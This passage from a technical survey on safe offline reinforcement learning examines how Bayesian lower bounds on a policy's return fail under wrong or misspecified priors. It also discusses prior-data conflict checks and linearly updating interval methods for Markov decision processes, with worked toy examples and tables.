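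Lobo and colleagues compare policies rather than bounds. They generate a dataset, combine it with Dirichlet priors, and draw two collections of environments from the posterior. They train each method on random 80% subsets of the first collection and test the resulting policies on the second. For each policy, they take the δ-quantile of its returns across the test environments, which they call the robust or percentile return.

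The table shows the average percentile returns at δ = 0.05. This version of RiverSwim has five states, the inventory problem has 30 states and 30 actions, and the pest population problem has 50 states and five actions. Higher returns are better, and all returns in the population problem are negative.

| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value-at-risk (quantile) | 68.54 | 457.95 | −4,577 |
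| Soft-robust | 61.79 | 460.60 | −6,933 |
| Credible region, weighted L1 | 67.90 | 454.10 | −5,408 |
| Credible region, plain L1 | 67.27 | 369.67 | −6,013 |
| Distribution-free (Hoeffding) | 51.52 | 0.00 | −9,127 |

In the inventory problem, replacing the distribution-free set with a plain credible region raises the percentile return from 0 to 370, and replacing the credible region with the quantile adds another 88. The weighted region, whose shape depends on approximate values, achieves 84 of those 88. In the population problem, it achieves only about 40% of the corresponding gain. Fitting the calculation to the value function therefore clearly helps, but how much of the benefit requires giving up credible regions depends on the problem.

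These numbers measure what each policy earns in the test environments, not how tight its bound is. A method can report a very low bound and still choose a good policy, because the choice depends only on how the bounds rank the actions. In RiverSwim, the plain L1 region, the plain and weighted L∞ regions, and the version of value-at-risk that assumes a normal posterior all score exactly 67.27, with no variation between training runs. They presumably all found the same policy, even though their ambiguity sets differ in size. In the inventory problem, the distribution-free policy earns 0, but the bound reported for it could be lower.

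Value-at-risk's lead also depends on δ. At δ = 0.15, it is still ahead in the population problems and about level with the soft-robust method in inventory. At δ = 0.3, the soft-robust method does better in RiverSwim and in the population problem. Lobo and colleagues suggest this is because the soft-robust method also maximises the average return, which matters more when the user needs less protection.

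The test environments come from the same posterior as the training environments, so the table cannot be used to detect a wrong prior. An overly optimistic prior would shift both sets in the same direction and make every method appear to earn more than it would in reality. The experiment shows how well each method optimises its percentile if the posterior is right.

### Posteriors over learned models

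The problems so far have at most 50 states. A robot's joint angles and speeds are continuous, so there is no finite list of states over which to divide δ, and researchers usually model the dynamics with neural networks. Recent work on such problems computes approximate posteriors to estimate returns or train better policies, but none of the three methods below comes with a certified lower bound on the return.

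The closest work is SOReL, introduced in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025). It trains an ensemble of networks from different random initial weights to predict rewards and next states, and treats the ensemble as a sample from the posterior. It then trains a policy with memory to earn a high average return across these models. To estimate the return before deployment, it runs the policy in the sampled models and takes the median return.

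The true return would be below the median about half the time even if the posterior were perfect, so the median is a poor choice for a user who wants a lower bound. Fellows and colleagues mention lower quantiles and the minimum as more cautious choices, but prefer the median because it is less sensitive to outliers. If the true environment were like one more draw from the posterior, the lowest return among M sampled models would be a valid bound with probability M/(M + 1). A 95% bound would therefore take at least 19 models, and the policy could not have been trained on any of them. SOReL trains the policy on the same ensemble that it uses for the estimate, and a policy tends to get higher returns in the models it was trained on.

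To judge whether an estimate deserves trust, SOReL computes a quantity called the posterior information loss. It measures how far the sampled models are from the true dynamics on average. If the models predict normal distributions, it is the sum of two terms:

information loss = error of the ensemble's average prediction + disagreement within the ensemble

Comparing the error and disagreement terms helps detect misspecification, where the model cannot represent the true dynamics. With a suitable model, both terms shrink at similar rates as data accumulate. If the error is much larger than the disagreement and stops shrinking, the ensemble's predictions agree closely but are wrong. Fellows and colleagues choose the network and ensemble settings so that the two terms are about equal and their sum is small.

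The true dynamics are unknown, so SOReL has to estimate the first term from prediction errors on the dataset. It can't measure errors for actions that aren't in the dataset. Fellows and colleagues accept that value estimates are biased when the data cover too little, and they rely on disagreement within the ensemble to reveal the problem. That works only if the models' predictions differ there, and they may not if all the models share a wrong assumption.

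The information loss also limits how much return the learned policy can lose compared with the best policy. Writing I for the largest information loss over all policies and R for the largest possible loss of return, the theorem states that

loss of return ≤ 2R · √(1 − exp(−I/(1 − γ)))

This bound is too loose to serve as a certificate. With γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is below R only if I is less than about 0.003. Even a small loss would not give the user a lower bound on the return, because the return of the best policy is unknown too. Fellows and colleagues extend the analysis to misspecified models, but they point out that bounds that add a fixed error to a term that shrinks with the data depend on constants that cannot be obtained in practice. They recommend monitoring the information loss instead.

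In their experiments, the median was a good estimate of the true return. They tested SOReL in five simulated environments with three random seeds, on datasets they had collected to cover a wide range of behaviour. They compared it with fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method for estimating a policy's value by regression. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the average absolute error was 70 for SOReL and 550 for fitted Q-evaluation. In Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, the errors were 120 and 470, excluding datasets for which the information loss was badly balanced. When SOReL was wrong on small datasets, it tended to underestimate the return. The true returns stayed within the range predicted by the sampled models once the two terms were in balance, but the paper attaches no confidence level to that range.

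*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* aims at better policies and deliberately avoids pessimism. Its posterior is a set of weights on ten learned models. A model gains weight when its predictions agree with the algorithm's current estimates of the action values, rather than when it makes the recorded transitions more likely. These weights can be very concentrated. In Half-Cheetah, with the setting used in the main experiments, the ten models were equivalent to at most about two equally weighted ones, so a 5% quantile computed from them would mean very little.

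The paper reports an average score of 91.2 over 18 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of offline problems, compared with 88.2 for the best competing method. On this scale, 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. The average covers four random seeds. The reported p-value of 0.029 is for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. For a user who needs a safe estimate, it matters more that the models consistently predicted higher returns than the policies earned. The paper presents this as evidence that the method avoids excessive pessimism. The method uses no outside knowledge of the dynamics, and the paper leaves informative priors, learned by generative models, to future work.

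Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026) have a similar aim in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*. They replace the average over all dynamics models with a weighted average over a subset of them, which makes the policy easier to optimise. They prove that this changes the objective by only a bounded amount and that their algorithm steadily improves the policy until it converges. Neither result is a substitute for a lower bound on return that holds with a stated confidence, because a policy can improve at every step and still have a lower return than its user needs.

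## How a wrong prior makes the guarantee fail

The Bayesian safety theorems assume that the true transition probabilities P* are drawn from the user's prior. In the toy problem, the user with the wrong prior (4, 2, 14) expects the third successor to have a probability of about 0.7. After the user observes counts of 3, 2 and 5, the 10% quantile of the posterior for this probability is 0.52. The user reports 0.52 as a safe return estimate at 90% confidence, but the true return is 0.5.

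One false bound proves little, because the user accepted that one in ten would be false. To measure how often the bound is false, we hold P* fixed and vary the dataset. The bound depends on the data only through how many times the third successor appears. If it appears four times in ten, the posterior probability of a return of 0.5 or less is 13%, so the 10% quantile is below 0.5 and the bound is true. If it appears five times, that probability falls to 7% and the bound is false. The third successor appears five or more times in 62% of datasets, so the bound has a nominal confidence of 90% but a coverage of only 38%.

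The L1 credible region leaves a wider margin than the quantile, and its bound of 0.48 for the observed dataset was correct. Over repeated datasets, the bound still fails 38% of the time.

### The guarantee is an average over the prior

The theorem itself is correct, but its 10% is an average over environments drawn from the prior. Under the wrong prior, the failures are very unevenly spread:

| True return | Share of datasets in which the bound is false |
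| --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.6 | 17% |
| 0.7 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 0% |

The prior assigns only a 3% probability to returns of 0.5 or less, so the high failure rates at those returns barely affect the average. A user whose environment has a true return of 0.5 gets no benefit from the low failure rates at 0.7 and 0.8.

The average does survive a small error in the prior. Suppose the user's environment comes from some population of environments, and the prior describes that population imperfectly. The failure rate over the population is then at most

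δ + TV(population, prior)

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The reason is that an environment generates data in the same way whichever distribution it came from. Pairs of an environment and a dataset therefore differ in distribution by no more than the environments do, and "the bound is false" is an event about such a pair.

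If the population in the toy problem follows the accurate prior (6, 4, 10) but the user has the wrong one, the distance between the two return distributions is about 0.65, so the failure rate can be at most 75%. The actual rate is about 59%. The limit is useless for a single fixed P*, because a continuous prior gives any one environment zero probability, which makes the distance 1.

*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for learners that act while they learn. One such learner, Thompson sampling, repeatedly draws an environment from its posterior and takes the best action for that environment. If average rewards are between 0 and 1, a wrong prior changes its expected total reward over H steps by at most 2H² times the total variation distance between the wrong prior and the correct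 one. The factor H² is unavoidable in the worst case. Over ten steps the expected total reward cannot exceed 10, so the bound is informative only for distances below 0.05.

### How much data a wrong prior needs

Let p be the true probability of the third successor, k the prior strength and p + b the prior mean, so that b is the prior's error. The prior acts like k earlier observations in which the third successor appeared kb times too often. This shifts the posterior mean by

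kb / (k + n)

In the toy problem, k is 20 and b is 0.2, so the surplus is four appearances. In n real observations, the number of appearances varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(n·p(1 − p)). The surplus is negligible only if it is much smaller than this random variation, which requires

n ≫ k²b² / (p(1 − p))

The right-hand side is 64 in the toy problem. With 64 observations, the surplus equals one standard deviation, which is far from negligible.

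| Observations | Weight of the prior | Bias of the estimate | Bound false, accurate prior | Bound false, wrong prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 67% | 0.133 | 1% | 62% |
| 100 | 17% | 0.033 | 10% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.004 | 10% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.0004 | 10% | 11% |

With 1,000 observations, the prior has a weight of 2% and moves the estimate by only 0.004. The bound still fails 1.5 times as often as it should because the margin between the estimate and the bound has also shrunk, to about 0.02. The bias falls like 1/n and the margin like 1/√n, so the ratio of bias to margin falls slowly, like 1/√n.

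The threshold is proportional to the square of the prior strength, k. A prior with the same mean but a strength of 5 lowers the threshold from 64 to 4, and its bound fails in 17% of datasets of ten observations. Users do not know b, but they can lower the threshold by choosing a smaller k.

Raising the confidence level helps but does not restore the guarantee. Under the wrong prior, a 99% bound is false in 5.5% of datasets of size ten, more than five times the accepted rate of 1%.

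The Bernstein–von Mises theorem explains why the failure rates in the table approach 10%. In a smooth model that has a fixed number of parameters and can represent the truth, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on an efficient estimate as data accumulate, and the prior's influence disappears. The coverage of a credible set then approaches its nominal level, as *On frequentist coverage errors of Bayesian credible sets in moderately high dimensions* (2018) explains. The theorem can fail in models with infinitely many parameters, because the posterior spread and the actual sampling spread can shrink differently. *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"* (2014) describes such a case.

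The usual defence of a wrong prior is that it only needs to give the truth some small probability, because the data will eventually correct it. Simchowitz and colleagues call this the "grain of truth" argument. Their counterexample is a news site that has only a few chances to recommend an article before a new visitor leaves. An offline user is in a similar position, because the dataset is already complete when the user computes the bound.

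### Errors that more data do not correct

The sample-size rule applies to each state-action pair separately, with n the number of observations of that pair. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* notes that an offline dataset covers only a limited set of pairs. For a missing pair, n is 0, so unless the prior links the pairs, the bias stays at b however large the rest of the dataset is. If the toy problem has a second action that never occurs in the data, the wrong prior gives that action a 90% bound of 0.57. If the action's true return is also 0.5, this bound is false in every dataset.

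A second kind of permanent error occurs when the prior rules out transitions that can happen. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it runs, breaks down with probability 2% at each step, and earns nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.95, a user whose prior makes breakdowns impossible is certain that the return is 20, but the true return is 14.5. A dataset of ten recorded steps has an 82% chance of containing no breakdown, and a dataset of a hundred steps has a 13% chance.

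*On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) lists full support among the conditions of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which means the prior must not rule out any region of the parameter space. A Dirichlet parameter of 0.001 for breakdowns meets this condition, and the first recorded breakdown would correct the estimate. Until then, the bound is still practically 20. Full support is therefore enough in the long run, but it gives almost no protection against a rare event missing from the dataset.

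The third kind of error is a wrong parametric form. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, reviews what happens when no parameter value reproduces the true distribution. Under regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates on the parameter whose distribution is closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse a distribution predicts the data on average than the true one does. The posterior is again approximately normal for large n, but its variance is generally wrong. Per observation, the two variances are

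posterior: 1/D  estimator: V/D²

where D is the average curvature of the log-likelihood at the closest parameter and V is the variance of its slope. If the model is correct, V equals D and the variances agree.

The inventory example shows both problems. The user believes that daily demand is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean. In reality, demand is 0 on half the days and 4 on the other half, so its mean and standard deviation are both 2. Here D is 1 and V is 4. With plenty of data, the posterior settles on the correct mean, but it is only half as wide as it should be. A 90% lower bound on the average remaining stock is then false in about 26% of datasets, and more data do not reduce this error rate.

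Suppose the return is instead the probability of ending the day above the lowest stock level, which is where a demand of 4 leaves the stock. The fitted normal curve puts this probability at 93%, but the true value is 50%. As the posterior narrows around the wrong answer, the bound's failure rate rises towards 100%.

*Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023) calls a credible set well calibrated if its coverage approaches the nominal level, and *Variational bagging* (2025) warns that misspecified models do not in general achieve this. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) finds that credible sets may be overconfident or conservative, depending on the true distribution. If the standard deviation of demand were 0.5 instead of 2, the bound on average stock would fail in only about 0.5% of datasets. Fellows and colleagues' method compares prediction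 error with ensemble disagreement to try to detect such miscalibration.

### How errors build up over many steps

A wrong prior distorts every state it covers, and the Bellman equation passes the distortions along. Suppose a user evaluates a policy in a model with the wrong transition probabilities and gets the value function v̂. The one-step error e(s) is the average of v̂ over next states under the model minus its average under the truth. A recursion that Lin and colleagues use in a proof then gives

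claimed return − true return = the average, over real runs of the policy, of γ·e(s₀) + γ²·e(s₁) + γ³·e(s₂) + …

where s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that the policy visits. Errors with opposite signs cancel. But if the prior is too optimistic everywhere, each step adds to the total.

The simulation lemma limits how large the total can get. With known rewards between 0 and 1 and transition probabilities that are wrong by at most ε in L1 distance, the original version limits the error in value to

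γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that this grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the growth cannot continue indefinitely. The original proof allows a fresh error of ε at every step, which soon adds up to more than the whole probability. They track the overlap between the true and modelled state distributions instead, which is still at least (1 − ε/2)^t after t steps. This gives the limit

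1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

and no smaller limit holds in general. The machine that breaks down is a worst case of this kind, with ε/2 equal to 0.02 and an error of 5.5.

If every state had the same transition errors as the toy problem, ε would be 0.27 after ten observations under the wrong prior. With γ = 0.95, the original lemma would then bound the error in value at 51, which is useless because no return can exceed 20. Lobel and Parr's bound would be 14.3. After 1,000 observations of every pair, ε is only 0.008, but the error in value can still reach 1.4, or 7% of the largest possible return.

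How often a bound fails depends on how its margin grows as errors build up. Suppose the return is the sum of six separate copies of the toy problem, each with ten observations and the same wrong prior. The six biases total 0.8. Random errors partly cancel, so the posterior standard deviation of the total is only √6 times that of one copy. The exact 10% quantile of the total is then a false bound in more than 99.9% of datasets, compared with 62% for a single copy. The sample-size rule becomes six times stricter for each pair.

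By contrast, a bound that handles the states separately has a failure rate below 1%. It gives each copy a failure probability of 0.1/6 and adds six full margins of about 0.19 each, which more than cover the biases. The excess margin in rectangular methods therefore also protects against a moderately wrong prior, and a method that removes the excess removes this protection. However, with a prior of the same mean and a strength of 50, even the separate bound is false in more than 99% of datasets.

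### What optimisation does to prior errors

The discussion so far assumes a fixed policy. A user who picks the policy with the highest bound will tend to pick one that the prior overrates.

Suppose the toy problem has two actions with the same wrong prior and a true return of 0.5 each, but only the first occurs in the data. The data usually pull the first action's bound down, while the second's stays at 0.57. The first action has the higher bound only if the third successor appears at least seven times in ten, so the search picks the action without data in 83% of datasets. The reported bound is false in every dataset because it is always at least 0.57, which is above the true return of either action.

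The guarantee can also fail when the data cover every action and the prior is right on average. Suppose there are ten actions, each with a true return of 0.5 and ten observations. The prior has strength 20, and its estimates are 0.2 too high for five actions and 0.2 too low for the other five. The 90% bound is false 31% of the time for an action chosen at random, but 99% of the time for the action with the highest bound. A Bayesian user can search over policies without widening the bound only if the prior is right, because the search tends to select policies whose returns a wrong prior overestimates.

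Optimisation also moves the policy away from the one that collected the data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the simulation lemma, which splits the error into the model's error under the data-collecting policy and the divergence between that policy and the new one. A model that fits the dataset well can therefore be badly wrong about a policy that acts differently.

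The policy also earns less than the best one. Lobel and Parr show that a policy optimised in a wrong model loses at most twice the bound on the value error, because the model may underestimate the best policy's value and overestimate the chosen policy's value. The overestimate matters more for a safe estimate because it makes the reported return too high.

Overrated actions are a practical problem in large systems too. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) train policies on an ensemble of learned models without penalising actions that the data lack. When they simulated only a few steps and used a learned value function for the rest, the value estimates became far too high. Longer simulations reduced this overestimation because the discount shrinks the weight of the learned value. With γ = 0.99, this weight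 is 0.90 after ten steps and 0.08 after 256. But longer simulations rely more on the model, so Ni and colleagues stop a simulation when the ensemble's uncertainty is too high.

### When the error is on the safe side

A prior that understates the return leaves the lower bound valid but makes it looser. For example, the prior (8, 6, 6) has strength 20 and gives the third successor a mean probability of 0.3. With the observed counts, it gives a 90% bound of 0.26, compared with 0.29 for the flat prior and 0.38 for the accurate one. The bound is false in none of the datasets of ten observations, about 2% of those of a hundred, and 6% of those of a thousand. However, the looser bound may lead the user to reject a good policy, and the flat prior would have served them better.

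Whether a wrong prior errs on the safe side depends on the rewards. The prior (4, 2, 14) made the bound fail in 62% of datasets, but it would be cautious if the first successor were the valuable one, because the return under this prior would be 0.2 and the true return would be 0.3. In a problem with many steps, the values of the successors are themselves results of the calculation, so it can be hard to know in advance which errors are cautious.

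Understating a return is also dangerous when a user is deciding whether to replace a policy. The usual test requires the new policy to beat the old policy's best-case return. If the prior is too pessimistic about the old policy, the estimate of that best case is too low, and the user may switch to a worse policy.

### Is a bound that depends on the prior worth having?

A NeurIPS reviewer of Petrik and Russell's paper objected that Bayesian safety is "tightly bound to the accuracy of the prior". The reviewer argued that safety guarantees are mainly useful when they hold in any MDP, whatever the user knows about it, as distribution-free bounds do. The reviewer also asked for experiments in which safety matters, for example with a bad prior. After the authors' response, the reviewer recommended acceptance, and the meta-review judged the experiments adequate to support the theory. The published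 paper contains no test with a deliberately bad prior.

The objection is right about coverage, as the 62% failure rate shows. The main counterargument is that coverage is not quite what the user wants, because it averages over datasets the user never saw. The Bayesian guarantee, as Petrik and Russell stress, is conditional on the dataset the user has. As an extreme example, suppose someone ignores the data in the toy problem, rolls a ten-sided die, and reports a bound of 1 if it shows a ten and 0 otherwise. This procedure has at least 90% coverage in every environment, but a user given a bound of 1 has no reason to believe it. Sensible frequentist methods are much better than this, but their guarantee still describes the procedure rather than the particular policy the user wants to know about.

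There is also a practical argument for using a prior. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* describes frequentist methods for handling model errors as either very conservative or computationally infeasible, and points out that a prior keeps a few unrepresentative observations from dominating the estimate. In the toy problem, the accurate prior gives a bound of 0.38 and fails in only 1% of datasets of ten, but it is difficult to know that a prior is accurate.

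The reviewer also asked why a user who has an accurate prior and can sample from the posterior shouldn't ignore robustness and choose the policy with the highest expected return.

An expected return does not show how badly things might go. In the toy problem with the flat prior, the recorded action has an expected return of 0.46 and a 90% bound of 0.29. Suppose a second action has no data and a Beta(2, 2) prior for the third successor. Its expected return is higher, at 0.50, but its bound is only 0.20. A user who can tolerate an occasional bad result should take the second action, but a hospital that must justify a treatment policy before using it may well prefer the first. Both choices are reasonable with an accurate prior, so having one does not determine whether to maximize the expected return or the bound.

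Taking the posterior mean does not avoid the problem of a wrong prior either. Under the wrong prior, the posterior mean is above the true return in 99% of datasets of ten observations, while the quantile is above it in 62%. The margin the user adds for sampling error also offsets some of the prior's error.

The case for expected return is stronger when the policy can learn after deployment. Ni and colleagues demonstrate this with two slot-machine arms and 100 pulls. The first arm pays out half the time, and the second never occurs in the dataset. An algorithm with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always pulls the first arm. The Bayesian agent briefly tries the second and then commits to the better one. It loses little if the second arm is worse and gains a lot if it is better. For example, ten trial pulls of an arm that never pays reduce the expected total from 50 to 45, while ten pulls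 of an arm that always pays can lead to a total of 100. Their position paper describes the same mechanism in general terms: the offline posterior becomes the prior for deployment, and new experience updates it.

Such an agent can correct some errors in its prior if it can try an unknown action without losing too much and if, under that prior, it has a reason to try. In the slot-machine experiment, the models' predictions for the unseen arm varied widely, and some predicted that it was the better arm. If all of them had wrongly predicted a payout well below one half, the agent would have had little reason to pull that arm and would never have collected the data to correct the mistake.

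## Checking a prior against the data

A posterior from a wrong prior is as narrow as one from an accurate prior, so its width does not reveal the error. But counts like the recorded ones should be reasonably likely under a correct prior. In *Bayesian Linear Regression*, Walter and Augustin (2009) call it prior-data conflict when the data are rather unexpected under the prior and the sample is too small to remove the prior's influence.

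### Prior predictive checks

Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, splits a Bayesian model into a predictive part, for criticising the model, and a posterior part, for estimation. The predictive part is the prior predictive distribution, which gives the probability of every possible dataset before any data are seen. To sample from it, one draws an environment from the prior and then a dataset from that environment. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, recommend using the posterior only if a check based on this distribution does not discredit the model.

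Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, narrow the check to the part of the data that depends on the prior. With one unknown distribution over next states, that part is the counts. Once the counts are fixed, every prior gives the same probability to each order in which the transitions could have occurred. For two outcomes and a Beta prior with parameters α and β, the probability of t successes in n trials is

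m(t) = C(n, t) · B(α + t, β + n − t) / B(α, β)

where C(n, t) is the binomial coefficient and B is the beta function. The P-value is the total probability of all outcomes that are no more likely than the observed one.

The check works well for large errors in the prior. Evans and Moshonov tested a Beta prior with parameters 5 and 20, whose mean is 0.2, against ten observations. When the true probability was 0.9, they drew nine successes and got a P-value of 0.0001. When it was 0.25, they drew one success and got a P-value of 0.74.

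The error in the toy problem is smaller. The wrong prior (4, 2, 14) gives the third successor a Beta prior with parameters 14 and 6. Under that prior, the probability of five or fewer appearances in ten is 0.19. The P-value is 0.25 because it also counts the outcome of ten appearances, which is less likely than five. Checking all three counts together gives a P-value of 0.21. None of these values is small enough to raise concern, yet the user's 90% bound of 0.52 is already above the true return of 0.5.

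Other datasets of ten observations give the following results under the same prior:

| Appearances of the third successor | Probability of that many or fewer | 90% bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

At a threshold of 5%, only three or fewer appearances raise an alarm, and in all of those datasets the bound is true. A low count shows that the prior is optimistic, but it also lowers the bound. The bound is false when the count is high enough to agree with the prior. A user who switches to the flat prior after every alarm therefore still reports a false bound in 62% of datasets, the same as without the check. With a threshold of 20%, five appearances would also raise an alarm, but the bound would still be false in 38% of datasets, and a user whose prior was right would get a false alarm 19% of the time.

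### What a small dataset can reveal

Ten observations are too few to distinguish a probability of 0.5 from one of 0.7. Even if the prior put all its probability on 0.7, five or fewer appearances would have a probability of 0.15. A check that finds no conflict on a small dataset is therefore weak evidence for the prior.

More data strengthen the check only up to a point. If the third successor appears in half of the transitions, the lower-tail probability is 0.05 with 100 transitions and, as the dataset grows, approaches 0.03, the prior probability of a return of 0.5 or less. Evans and Jang (2011), in *A limit result for the prior predictive*, prove that in general the P-value tends to a measure of how surprising the true value is under the prior. If the true value is only mildly surprising, even a very large dataset will therefore give only mild evidence against the prior.

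Pooling the counts from several state-action pairs can reveal an error that they share. Suppose six copies of the toy problem all have the wrong prior, and the third successor appears five times in ten in each copy. The total is 30, but the prior predicts 42 on average and gives a total of 30 or less a probability of about 0.5%. Checking each copy separately would not flag the error. However, pooling in this way misses errors that cancel, such as when a prior overrates half the actions and underrates the other half. Checking every pair separately produces false alarms, about two in 40 checks at the 5% level when the prior is right.

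No check can test the prior for a state-action pair that never occurs in the dataset, even though the bound for such a pair depends entirely on the prior. With no observations, the only possible count is zero, which has probability 1 under every prior.

A parametric model needs a separate check of its form. In the inventory example with normal demand and known variance, the prior check uses only the average demand. Demand that is always 0 or 4 can have exactly the average that the prior predicts and so pass the check, but a histogram of the sales would show that demand isn't normal. Evans and Moshonov advise checking the model first and the prior only if the model passes.

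### After a conflict

If the check finds a conflict, Evans and Moshonov consider it hard to justify changing the prior just to remove it. They prefer to collect more data, which an offline user cannot do, or to use a noninformative prior. A flat prior on a success probability never conflicts with the counts, because it makes every number of successes equally likely. In *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference*, Evans, Guttman and Li (2017) extend the check to Dirichlet priors and respond to a conflict by lowering the prior's strength.

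One can also ask whether the conflict makes a practical difference. Evans and Moshonov compare the most probable value under the informative prior with the one under the flat prior. For a Beta prior of strength k with both parameters at least 1, the two differ by at most

(k − 2) / (k + n − 2)

With a strength of 20, it takes 342 observations to guarantee a difference of at most 0.05. Comparing the bounds under the two priors is useful even when the check finds no conflict, because it shows how much of the reported return comes from the choice of prior. In the toy problem, the bound is 0.52 under the wrong prior and 0.29 under the flat one, so the prior accounts for 0.23.

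### Intervals that react to conflict

Another approach is to make the posterior itself respond to conflict between prior and data. Walter, Augustin and Coolen (2011) argue in *On Prior-Data Conflict in Predictive Bernoulli Inferences* that a posterior should be less precise when the two disagree strongly. Walter and Augustin had already proposed a method for this in *Imprecision and prior-data conflict in generalized Bayesian inference* (2009). Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) apply that method to MDPs in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, calling it linearly updating intervals.

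The user gives each transition a prior interval from L to U for its probability, and a strength interval, which states the minimum and maximum number of observations the prior counts for. After N observations of the state-action pair, of which c went to the successor in question, the new ends are

new L = (n·L + c) / (n + N)

new U = (n·U + c) / (n + N)

The lower and upper ends can use different values of n. For the lower ends, n is the maximum strength if every successor's observed share is at or above its own L. If any share is below its L, n is the minimum strength for all the lower ends of that pair. Similarly, the upper ends use the minimum strength if any share is above its U, and the maximum strength otherwise. Both ends of the strength interval then increase by N.

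Suppose the user in the toy problem believes the third successor's probability is between 0.6 and 0.8, and gives every transition a strength interval from 5 to 20. The observed counts are again 3, 2 and 5.

| Successor | Prior interval | Observed share | New interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.10 to 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.23 to 0.33 |
| Second | 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Third | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.53 to 0.70 |

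The third successor's share of 0.5 is below its lower end of 0.6, so all three lower ends are updated with strength 5. No share is above its upper end, so the upper ends are updated with strength 20. The third successor's interval then runs from (5 · 0.6 + 5)/15 = 0.53 to (20 · 0.8 + 5)/30 = 0.70. Without the conflict rule, both ends would use strength 20 and the interval would run from 0.57 to 0.70.

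The lower end moves two thirds of the way to the observed share of 0.5, and the upper end moves one third of the way. The interval widens if the upper end moves little enough. For example, a strength interval from 5 to 50 would give a new interval from 0.53 to 0.75, which is wider than the prior interval.

The rule does not always make the result more cautious. Suppose the counts are 4, 3 and 3. The third successor's share is now far below its interval, and the first successor's share of 0.4 is above the upper end of its own interval, 0.35. Both ends then use strength 5, so the third successor's interval shrinks to between 0.40 and 0.47 even though the data are more surprising. A rule that checked each successor only against its own interval would give 0.40 to 0.63. With two successors and matching intervals, such as 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.4, a conflict at one end always brings a conflict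 at the other, so the interval can never widen under the printed rule.

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies an adaptation of the method to a dataset of sampled paths, which is closer to the offline setting. It describes a simpler rule that uses the maximum strength if all the shares lie within their intervals and the minimum strength otherwise. Both ends of an interval always use the same strength, so a conflict moves the interval toward the data faster but also narrows it faster.

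With a fixed dataset, the user also has to decide whether to split the data into batches. Splitting the ten transitions into two batches with counts (2, 0, 3) and (1, 2, 2) gives the third successor an interval from 0.53 to 0.60, while a single batch gives 0.53 to 0.70. Small batches produce conflicts by chance, so it seems better to process the whole dataset at once.

### What the intervals do not guarantee

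The lower end of 0.53 is above the true probability of 0.5, so a robust MDP built from these intervals still gives a false bound. No choice of strengths would prevent this here, because the new lower end is a weighted average of 0.6 and the observed share of 0.5, and the prior keeps some weight however weak it is.

The intervals have no stated confidence level, even under a nearly uninformative prior. Suilen and colleagues' default prior interval runs from 0.0001 to 0.9999, with strengths from 5 to 10. If a successor's true probability is 0.04, one appearance in ten observations is enough to put the lower end at 0.05 or above, so the lower end is too high in 34% of such datasets. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, point out that linearly updating intervals are not guaranteed to contain the true MDP, though these intervals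 were tighter in tests.

Suilen and colleagues compare them with intervals from Hoeffding's inequality, which are meant to contain the whole true MDP with a stated probability. Their printed formula would not achieve this, because it divides the width of each interval by the number of transitions. It should divide the permitted error rate instead, as in the union bound, which makes the intervals wider. In a grid world with 1,450 transitions, 1,000 observations of a state–action pair and an error rate of 1%, the half-width should be about 0.08, but the printed formula gives 0.00004. Even correct Hoeffding intervals would be a weak baseline. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) notes that Clopper–Pearson intervals, which use exact binomial probabilities, are typically tighter.

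When a state-action pair has no data, a linearly updating interval stays at the prior interval. Methods with coverage guarantees instead use the interval from 0 to 1, as *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) explains.

### Experiments with new data

Suilen and colleagues' method alternates between updating the intervals and collecting new trajectories. It explores with a policy that is optimal under the most favourable probabilities in the intervals, and it can stop at any time and return a robust policy. They ran it 100 times on each of six problems, including a chain of 30 states, a 99-armed bandit and two betting games. Linearly updating intervals were the first to reach an optimal policy in every problem, although the Hoeffding intervals did about equally well in the chain and the grid world. In the chain, both methods picked wrong actions around the fifth trajectory and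 needed about 100 trajectories to recover. A third interval method, adapted from the reinforcement learning algorithm UCRL2, picked wrong actions around trajectory 1,000 and recovered only after 100,000.

The policies from all three interval methods usually earned at least the return that the intervals predicted. Point estimates overstated the return more often.

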